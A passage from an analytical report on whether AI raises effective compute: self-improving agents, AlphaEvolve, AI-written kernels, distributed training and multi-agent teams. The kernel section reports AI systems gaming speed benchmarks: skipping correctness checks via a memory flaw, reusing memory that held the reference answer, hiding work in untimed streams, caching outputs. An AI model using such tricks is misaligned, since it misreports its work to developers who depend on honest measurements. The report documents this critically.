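The archive was essential. Without it, one bad edit made all later ones harder, and the Polyglot score didn't improve. Letting agents improve the editor helped less. The SWE-bench score rose 30 points when agents could change the editor and 19 points when the editor stayed fixed, though progress with the fixed editor tapered off quickly.

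The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run of about two weeks, compared with $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. The full system cost about $730 per percentage point gained and the fixed-editor version about $530, while the extra 11 points cost about $1,100 each. Self-modification therefore made further gains possible, but at a higher cost per point. The better agents also generally cost more to run than the first one, so some of the improvement may have come from using more computing on each task, which would not count as a gain in effective compute.

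The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the scaffold evolved for that benchmark raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three more tasks out of 225. The Polyglot scaffold may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that attempted the tasks during evolution.

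Many parts of the system never changed, including the rules for selecting parents, the method of diagnosis, the benchmark and, most importantly, the underlying language models. In principle an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because it would take too much computing.

The SWE-bench results should also be read with caution. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many tests in the audited sample rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure can't easily explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model. But a better scaffold might help a model use solutions it remembers, and faulty tests can reward guessing what they check. The diagnosing model also saw the benchmark's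 private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had hard-coded solutions to particular tasks.

### Cheaper searches in 2026

Later systems found improvements with fewer attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changed the search to pick parent agents by how well all their descendants perform, because an agent that solves tasks well may not produce good descendants.

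*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editor better evidence for each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the editor one failed attempt. This one can also show it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents from different lines at the same task. If one agent succeeds where another fails, comparing their attempts helps identify the cause. With 200 test attempts and 24 edits each, the new system raised its score on a subset of Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the two reached 78.3% and 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot also raised scores on two other benchmarks by 10 and 13 points, so its gains were not limited to Polyglot.

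Testing is usually the most expensive step. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, reduced its cost by having a language model compare the code of two agents and predict which is better. A statistical model turns the results into a ranking. If agent $i$ has strength $\theta_i$, the probability that the judge prefers it to agent $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

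Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. The search can continue from promising agents while their tests are still running. It started from the same scaffold as the Darwin Gödel Machine and also used o3-mini to attempt the tasks. After 30 edits and about $150, it reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% after 80 edits for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three repeat runs of the search scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. A newer model wrote the edits, which may explain part of the advantage.

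*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can decide which edits to keep without testing each candidate on tasks. One reason to avoid such tests is that repeated selection on the same benchmark may favour tricks that work only there. Without the tests, though, a wrong judgement can go uncorrected for longer, as it can when a language model labels its own answers.

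Later systems needed fewer resources to make gains, but people redesigned the searches. Within a single run, the procedure for choosing parents and testing children generally stayed as its designers had written it.

### Whether a later editor beats an earlier one

A rising benchmark score can't show by itself that an agent is getting better at improving agents. Liu and colleagues use a simplified model that helps to explain why. An agent has $L$ parts, $d$ of them faulty, and solves a task only if the $k$ parts that the task requires all work. Its chance of success is approximately

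$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

If a program has 20 parts and each task needs five of them, fixing one part when ten are faulty raises the success rate from about 3% to 5%. Fixing one when only two are faulty raises it from 59% to 77%. The later fix appears almost ten times as valuable, although the editor may be no better than before. The later fault is also harder to find, because fewer tasks fail and a random guess among the five parts used in a failed task hits a faulty one about a quarter of the time instead of half. In practice, scores near 100% have the opposite problem, because they leave little room for a better editor to raise them.

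The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment's comparison with a fixed editor doesn't settle the question either. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that the two runs go on to different agents, so their editors are no longer working on the same problem. A fair test would give an earlier and a later editor the same agent to edit.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Hyperagents*. They made the instructions for self-improvement editable along with the rest of the agent, and let the system practise on judging research papers and designing rewards for robots. They then kept its editor fixed and used it to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the same basic grading agent, the original editor achieved a median gain of 0 in 50 iterations, while the practised editors raised accuracy by 0.62. The practised editors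 had developed general methods, such as tracking performance and recording which earlier changes had worked.

This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs. The contrast is so large partly because the basic agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format. The test also compares only one practised version of the editor with the original, so it doesn't show whether the editor kept improving at a steady or rising rate.

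A longer experiment gave less support to the idea that improvements compound. When the editors could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that started with practised agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only five runs each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, but the result looks more like a head start than a permanently faster rate of improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that the language models, tasks and evaluation methods were fixed.

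A frozen model probably limits how much any scaffold can improve. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that improvement eventually reaches a ceiling, though progress may be uneven. On a public coding benchmark, they found that gains shrank toward zero with each round of revision, but the unsolved tasks were also fewer and harder. They proposed an experiment to test the argument but did not run it. The model also affects whether self-modification works at all. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that in STOP, an earlier system that rewrote its own improvement program, the rewritten program helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

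Changing the model can help more than many rounds of editing the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 iterations to raise o3-mini's score from 14% to 38% on its Polyglot subset. Liu and colleagues' starting agent, which used the 2026 language model Qwen3.6, solved 50.8% of a similar subset before it had edited itself. The starting scaffolds may have differed, but much of the difference in scores probably came from the newer model, which neither system had trained.

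## AI that gets more work out of the same hardware

A better scaffold can raise an agent's test scores without making any chip do more, so a more literal test of the proposal is whether AI systems can get more useful work out of existing machines. Google has reported several cases of this since 2025, and engineers can check most of them by measuring running time.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

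Automated searches for more efficient programs predate AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Google researchers popularised neural architecture search in 2017, and DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. Each searched for one kind of solution, which its designers had defined in advance. AlphaEvolve can work on almost any program whose results a computer can score.

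Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs and puts it into a prompt, together with other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
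4. The evaluator scores the edited program, often on small tests first so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
5. Promising programs join the database and can become parents.

AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs, along with others that preserve variety in features such as length and complexity. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to encryption software, describes this selection process.

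AlphaEvolve can tolerate many bad suggestions because the evaluator rejects them, but it works only on problems with an automatic evaluator. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a language model, and did no better with larger models. AlphaEvolve edits hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does worse with only a small model. Better language models should therefore make it a better optimiser.

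One of its best-known results reduces the amount of arithmetic. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. To multiply larger matrices, a program can treat them as 4 × 4 grids of blocks, split each block the same way, and so on. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows six levels of splitting, so the saving compared with Strassen's method would be

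$$1 - \left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^6 \approx 12\%$$

of the multiplications. This count ignores additions and the movement of data, so a real program might not run any faster. Neural networks also mostly use real numbers, which makes the method less relevant to them.

### Scheduling and training at Google

AlphaEvolve's practical results are less elegant but more relevant. A program called Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processor capacity is free, so that capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the rule it found gives that machine a score of

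$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The two ratios add up to the least when $c$ equals $m$, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3. One on which it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory scores about −10, because most of its memory would be left with little processor capacity to go with it.

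Novikov and colleagues tested candidate rules in a simulator that used past workloads, then checked the best one on more recent data. Google adopted that rule across its fleet, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of all computing resources. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would equal the capacity of 7,000 machines. The figure is Google's own, but it was measured after deployment, so it is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. Google chose this rule over one based on deep reinforcement learning, partly because it was a few lines of code that engineers could read and debug.

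AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, splitting them into tiles to balance arithmetic against moving data to and from memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size, timing each candidate rule on real TPUs. The search used half of the matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users, and Novikov and colleagues kept the other half for testing.

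The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Changing the tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation, so there was little risk of wrong results. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say such tuning had previously taken several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind (2025) said in the announcement that it had taken weeks.

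Even heavily optimised code can sometimes be made faster. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that a compiler had generated for FlashAttention, a kernel for the transformer's central operation. In one configuration on graphics processors, the kernel became 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. These gains apply to parts of one model during inference, so we can't calculate the speedup for the whole model without knowing how much of the running time those parts took.

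A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up its models of molecular forces about fourfold. At Google, the system took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The paper gave no new figures for scheduling or Gemini training, and a Google Cloud page about the product repeats the original 0.7%, 23% and 1%. The gains at other companies may have been larger because their code was less well tuned than Google's. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the starting condition of that code, and it was promoting a commercial service.

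### The arithmetic of small savings

Gains of 0.7% compound, so the number needed to double a fleet's capacity is

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.007} \approx 99$$

At the two-year pace of Moore's law, chips improved by 0.7% in about a week, so software would need another independent gain of that size every week to keep up. A 1% reduction in training time equals about 11 days of Moore's law, and it would take 69 such reductions to halve the training time.

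Better scheduling can't produce all of these gains, because it recovers only capacity that would otherwise be idle. It could double a fleet's output only if at least half the capacity was already idle.

The Gemini result runs into Amdahl's law instead. If a kernel takes up a fraction $f$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, training time falls by

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

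With $s$ = 1.23 and a reduction of 1%, $f$ is about 5.3%. (If "23% faster" means that the running time fell by 23%, $f$ is slightly over 4%.) The other 95% of the training time stays the same however fast the kernel becomes:

| Speed of the kernel | Reduction in Gemini's training time |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% |
| Twice as fast | 2.7% |
| Ten times as fast | 4.8% |
| Takes no time at all | 5.3% |

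To do better, engineers have to speed up the other parts too. About 19 kernels of this size would make up the entire training time. If AlphaEvolve made all of them 23% faster, training would be 1.23 times as fast, about 0.3 doublings or seven months of Moore's law. The next round would have to speed up the same kernels again, and the ceiling on utilisation limits how many rounds can succeed.

It is still reasonable to expect small gains to add up. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past progress in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If a search now takes days instead of months, engineers can run many more searches. AlphaEvolve can also work on training methods that need less arithmetic. The ceiling on utilisation doesn't limit gains of this kind, but testing each method requires a training run.

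So far, the published gains are small compared with overall progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of that progress.

As with architecture search, the savings have to exceed the computing that the search uses. Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating each candidate. If a search tested 2,000 candidates this way, it would use 200,000 chip-hours. A 1% saving would make up for that only after 20 million chip-hours of training, or almost three months on 10,000 chips. Timing a kernel should take far less than 100 hours of computing, and the largest developers train on a much larger scale, so the Gemini search probably saved much more computing than it used.

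The kernel result is also a small example of self-improvement, since Gemini models helped reduce the cost of training Gemini. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. They don't report whether a newer Gemini could find a comparable saving with less work, as Sunehag's criterion would require.

### AI-written kernels and false speed-ups

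Few engineers can write good kernels, so several groups have tried to automate the job. Many use KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to replace operations written in PyTorch, a neural-network library, with faster code that gives the same results.

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips.) Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user soon examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and apologised, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

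In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times (about 1.6 doublings). After they excluded flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times (about 0.6 doublings). Some kernels had achieved false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. On a stricter benchmark with more varied inputs, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, which computes a network's output. Gains were smaller in the backward pass, which works out the corrections to the weights.

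Even the valid gains are measured against PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one at a time. An expert could often beat that mode too, for example by combining several operations into one kernel.

Other teams found similar tricks. *Kevin* (2025), a study that trained a model to write kernels, found that KernelBench ran the reference program just before the new kernel and let the new kernel reuse the same memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), some generated code moved work into parallel streams that the timer didn't measure, and some stored earlier results and returned them when the same input address appeared again. Training that rewards measured speed reinforces such tricks along with real improvements.

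Honest measurements can also mislead. Many of KernelBench's original tasks finished within microseconds, so the time taken to start a kernel could hide the difference between good and bad code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the tasks, and one that replaces negative numbers with zero now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the median of repeated timings because some kernels' running times vary too much for the mean to be reliable.

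Peak throughput gives a simple way to catch impossible claims. A kernel can't finish faster than the chip can do the arithmetic or move the data, so its running time is at least

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak throughput}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 chip. The arithmetic takes about 137 billion FLOP, and the chip's peak is about 990 trillion FLOP per second, so the job needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen during the arithmetic, so it doesn't raise the minimum. Any kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds has skipped some work or made the timer give a wrong reading. A slower kernel may have done the same.

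Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) built a benchmark around such limits, *SOL-ExecBench*. It uses 235 tasks from 124 AI models and scores kernels on a scale where 0.5 matches a reference kernel and 1 reaches the hardware limit. An AI agent achieved a median score of 0.732, so it beat the reference on most tasks but usually fell short of the limit. The researchers flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions as attempts to game the test.

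This score is more informative than a speed-up because it accounts for how much improvement is possible. A kernel may still be far from the hardware limit after becoming three times as fast, or may reach it with a 10% gain.

Lin and colleagues also give the best argument for automating this work. Each new generation of chips adds features that old kernels don't use, and new types of AI model need new kernels, so human engineers may not be able to keep up. AI could then deliver gains repeatedly. But many of these gains depend on new chips, because chip designers raise the peak performance and the kernels help developers get closer to it. Kernel writing is therefore more a complement to better chips than a substitute for them.

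### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest recent speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model before release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) explains that Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast.

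Anthropic says only that the starting code trained a small model, not how well it was tuned. The speedup suggests that it was inefficient. If the final version does the same arithmetic on the same hardware, it can't exceed the hardware's peak throughput, so the original ran at most at 1/52 of peak, or about 1.9%. If Claude also found ways to do less arithmetic, the original may have used the chip better, but much of its work was unnecessary.

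Such a gain is therefore very unlikely on code that engineers have already tuned, unless they have missed a way to reduce the arithmetic. Anthropic similarly warns in a footnote that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on an expert-tuned kernel is probably a better guide to how much tuned code can improve, although AlphaEvolve used models from early 2025 and newer ones might find more.

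The task is much better evidence about the models than about hardware. The models all took the same test, so the rise in speedup from three to 52 times shows a large improvement in their ability to optimise code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and it calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research. That description seems fair for a few hours' work, but Anthropic doesn't report how far a researcher would get in a month. If Mythos Preview's version is already close to the hardware limit, the test may also stop being useful soon, because even a much better model couldn't score much higher.

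### AI-assisted chip design

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to help design chips. Its engineers gave AlphaEvolve a description of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and it found some unnecessary bits to remove. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. The contribution was modest, because the software that turns such descriptions into physical circuits had independently found the same improvement. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, but it gave no figure for how much faster or more efficient AlphaEvolve had made them.

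In the proposal, learning networks would take the place of better chips, so using AI to design better chips isn't evidence for it, however useful that becomes. A better circuit raises the peak throughput, or reduces the size or power use, of chips that a factory has yet to make, but it doesn't improve the machines already in a data centre. AI-designed chips also take time to manufacture and face the same limits on voltage and heat as any others.

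Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, several times faster. The faster simulations count as evidence for the proposal because they get more work out of existing computers. Any improvement in the chips printed with Substrate's process would not count, because those chips would be new hardware.

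## Whether connecting many models adds computing power

Faster kernels and better schedules get more from each individual machine, but the proposal also relied on connecting machines or modules. Huang expected computing power to grow through networks of machines, and Aimone expected modules to do more together than apart. A network could help in four ways, which have different effects on the number of operations.

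| What the network does | Example | Effect on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Uses machines that would stand idle | Training spread over distant computers | Adds operations |
| Activates only the parts a task needs | Mixture-of-experts models | Saves operations |
| Pools what separate copies have learned | Merging their weights | Saves learning the same thing twice |
| Divides or repeats work among agents | Teams and votes | Usually spends more |

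### Activating only part of a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with sets of smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. If $S(x)$ is the set that the router picks for input $x$, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the importance that the router gives it, the layer's output is

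$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

One example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Tran and Kiela (2026) used it in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. It has about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. At two FLOP per active weight, processing a token takes about 6 billion FLOP, compared with 60 billion in a dense model of the same total size.

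The real saving in computation is less than tenfold, because a dense model with 30 billion weights would probably perform better. The fair comparison is with the dense model that performs equally well using the least computation. In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the saving was then about half, or one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

The saving in arithmetic requires more memory and communication. The router may pick any expert, so all 30 billion weights have to be available, and at 16 bits each they take up 60 gigabytes. In larger models the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how limited links between chips led the designers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, to restrict how many machines each token could be sent to.

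Developers could try to extend this approach by doubling the number of experts while keeping 3 billion weights active. The arithmetic per token would stay about the same, but the model would need twice the memory, and each expert would train on half as much of the text. Each further doubling would therefore need more hardware and probably bring a smaller gain.

### Training on distant machines

Idle machines are the most direct source of extra computing power because using them requires no new chips, but communication between them is an obstacle. In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold identical copies of a model, process different examples, and exchange their proposed weight changes after every step. Avraham and colleagues note that home connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, while links in a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits. For a model with 8.6 billion 16-bit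 weights, each exchange moves about 34 gigabytes, twice the model's size, over every participant's connection. At 300 megabits per second, that takes about 15 minutes, compared with less than a second for a whole training step in a data centre.

DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication" training), a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges less frequent:

1. Each of $M$ groups of chips, called learners, starts with the same weights and gets its own share of the data.
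2. The learners train separately for $H$ steps.
3. They report how far their weights have moved, and the system averages these changes.
4. The system uses the average to update the shared weights, and the learners start again from there.

If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and $\theta_m$ for the weights of learner $m$ at the end, the average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

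With $H$ = 30, the learners communicate a thirtieth as often. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments at different times while training continues, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once.

Both versions still make fast learners wait for slow or broken ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed most of this waiting. After a short grace period, their central synchroniser merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

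In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average, so some chip failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure spent 58% of the machines' time on useful steps. Training with eight separate learners raised this to 88%, and the resulting models scored about the same on tests. The real experiments ran on thousands of chips at most.

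Douillard and colleagues also tested what happens when spare chips become available for part of a run. In the largest test, half the arithmetic took place with four times the usual number of learners, so the shortest possible training time was

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{4} = 0.625$$

of the original. They measured 0.62, so the spare chips lost almost nothing to coordination. The total arithmetic was the same as before, and the run simply finished sooner.

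Other groups have trained models over the public internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed each exchange and made exchanges less frequent. Each participant divided its weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at full precision, or 146 times fewer. Each participant saved what it didn't send and added it to its next update. Participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400.

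The last column below is an estimate that assumes six FLOP per weight for each training token.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Machines | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100 chips | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least eight B200 chips per participant | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
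| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 3 × 10²² FLOP |

Lidin and colleagues called their training run the largest of its kind as of March 2026. By the same formula, it used a little over half as much computing as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The two models had similar test scores, though their data and training recipes differed. Covenant-72B is good evidence that distant machines can train one large model together, but weak evidence that idle machines could do the same, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips.

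Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained with their Agora system, comes closer to using idle machines. They split the model into seven stages so that a home computer would need room for only one. Over 40 days, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of pooled computing capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s.

The pool was small, however, with a capacity of about 170,000 tokens per second. If that means peak throughput, about 26 H100s in a data centre could have done the same work, a tiny fraction of the GPUs in a system like Colossus.

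More volunteers would help, but the gain from using idle time is limited, as is the gain from raising utilisation. Graphics cards that are idle 90% of the time could do at most ten times as much work, or 3.3 doublings, even with no loss of efficiency. Once the cards are busy all day, further growth requires more cards.

### Merging what separate copies have learned

Developers can also train copies of a model on different things and then combine what the copies have learned. The simplest way to merge two models is to average each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. The result is no larger than either original, so running it takes no more computation. For example, a developer might train one copy on medical questions and another on legal ones, then average their weights in the hope of getting one model that can answer both.

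Averaging networks' weights makes sense only if the weights in the same position do the same job. Suppose two networks each have one unit that detects edges and one that detects corners, but in the opposite order. Both networks work, but their average has two units that each respond partly to edges and partly to corners. Copies that start from the same trained model usually avoid this problem because their units already have the same roles, but their weights may become too different to average well if they train separately for long enough. Networks that start from different random weights generally have the problem from the start.

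In a controlled test of DiLoCo, a form of repeated merging, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight learners that merged regularly. Without hardware failures, ordinary training averaged 70.1 on text tests and the merged learners averaged 69.8. On image tests the scores were 58.7 and 58.8. The merged model therefore learned about as much as the ordinary one from the same data and arithmetic, but no more.

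Whether sharing what models learn saves computation depends on the alternative. If 1,000 cars would otherwise learn the same roads separately, sharing could avoid up to 999 repetitions. Compared with training one central model on all the cars' data, merging the cars' models reduces communication but not computation. A large developer that trains one model and copies it to every user already avoids the repetition.

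### Dividing work among agents

Groups of AI agents often do better than one agent, but they usually also use more computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of grouping agents from the effect of extra computing. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and group design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and groups the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

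They tested four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers. In a centralised group, one agent assigns and checks the work, while agents in a decentralised group debate as equals. A hybrid group has a coordinator and also lets the other agents talk to each other. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
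|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%. Groups did well at financial analysis because the work can be divided, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the groups used part of their budget on messages about steps that one agent could have just done. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain because each setting used only 20 tasks.

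Coordination took many extra turns. A single agent used 7.2 turns on average, while independent agents used 11.4 (58% more) and hybrid groups used 44.3 (515% more). Kim and colleagues sometimes describe this overhead as a larger token budget, but that is hard to reconcile with their statement that the budgets were equal, so it is safer to treat it as a count of turns.

They fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ used by $n$ agents:

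$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. A budget of 4,800 tokens would allow only about 31 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent. The curve is based on averages for a few small groups, so the exact figure may well be wrong, but a fixed budget clearly leaves fewer tokens per turn as a group grows. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents, and a stronger one did best with fewer in debates.

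Groups of agents also tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the study's most robust finding, and it suggests that using a group for any given task becomes less valuable as models improve.

Tran and Kiela tested one agent and five group designs, including debates and teams that divide a question into steps, on questions that require several linked facts. They gave the single agent and each group the same total budget of thinking tokens. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% on average and the single agent 29.0%, though neither had room for much useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 41.8% to 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, it scored 42.6% and the best group design 42.3%.

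They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a group produces from $C$. Processing can't create information about the answer, so the information that each contains about $Y$ satisfies

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

The theorem assumes that an agent makes perfect use of what it sees. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked in steps did better than the single agent. The theorem also does not account for how hard the information is to use. A chess position determines the best move, but a player may still need a lot of calculation to find it. A group could therefore outperform a single agent by calculating better, even without extra information.

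So far, there is little sign that connecting many models consistently adds computing power. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team after an automated search had improved both, much as some agents improve by editing their own code. With the same number of model calls, the team's score rose by 11.2 points and the single agent's by 9.7, a difference well within the noise. When the team used two to three times as much computing as the single agent, both scored 73.9%.

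Teams of models can still save time by working in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight, while total token use kept rising as groups grew.

### Repeating work and taking a vote

A group can also give every agent the same question and take the most common answer. Suppose that 11 agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six are, which has a probability of

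$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

Accuracy rises by 15 points, and the amount of computation rises elevenfold. With 101 voters, accuracy would reach about 98%, but this would take 101 times as much computation. Voting therefore uses extra operations to improve accuracy, which can be worthwhile, but it does not supply those operations.

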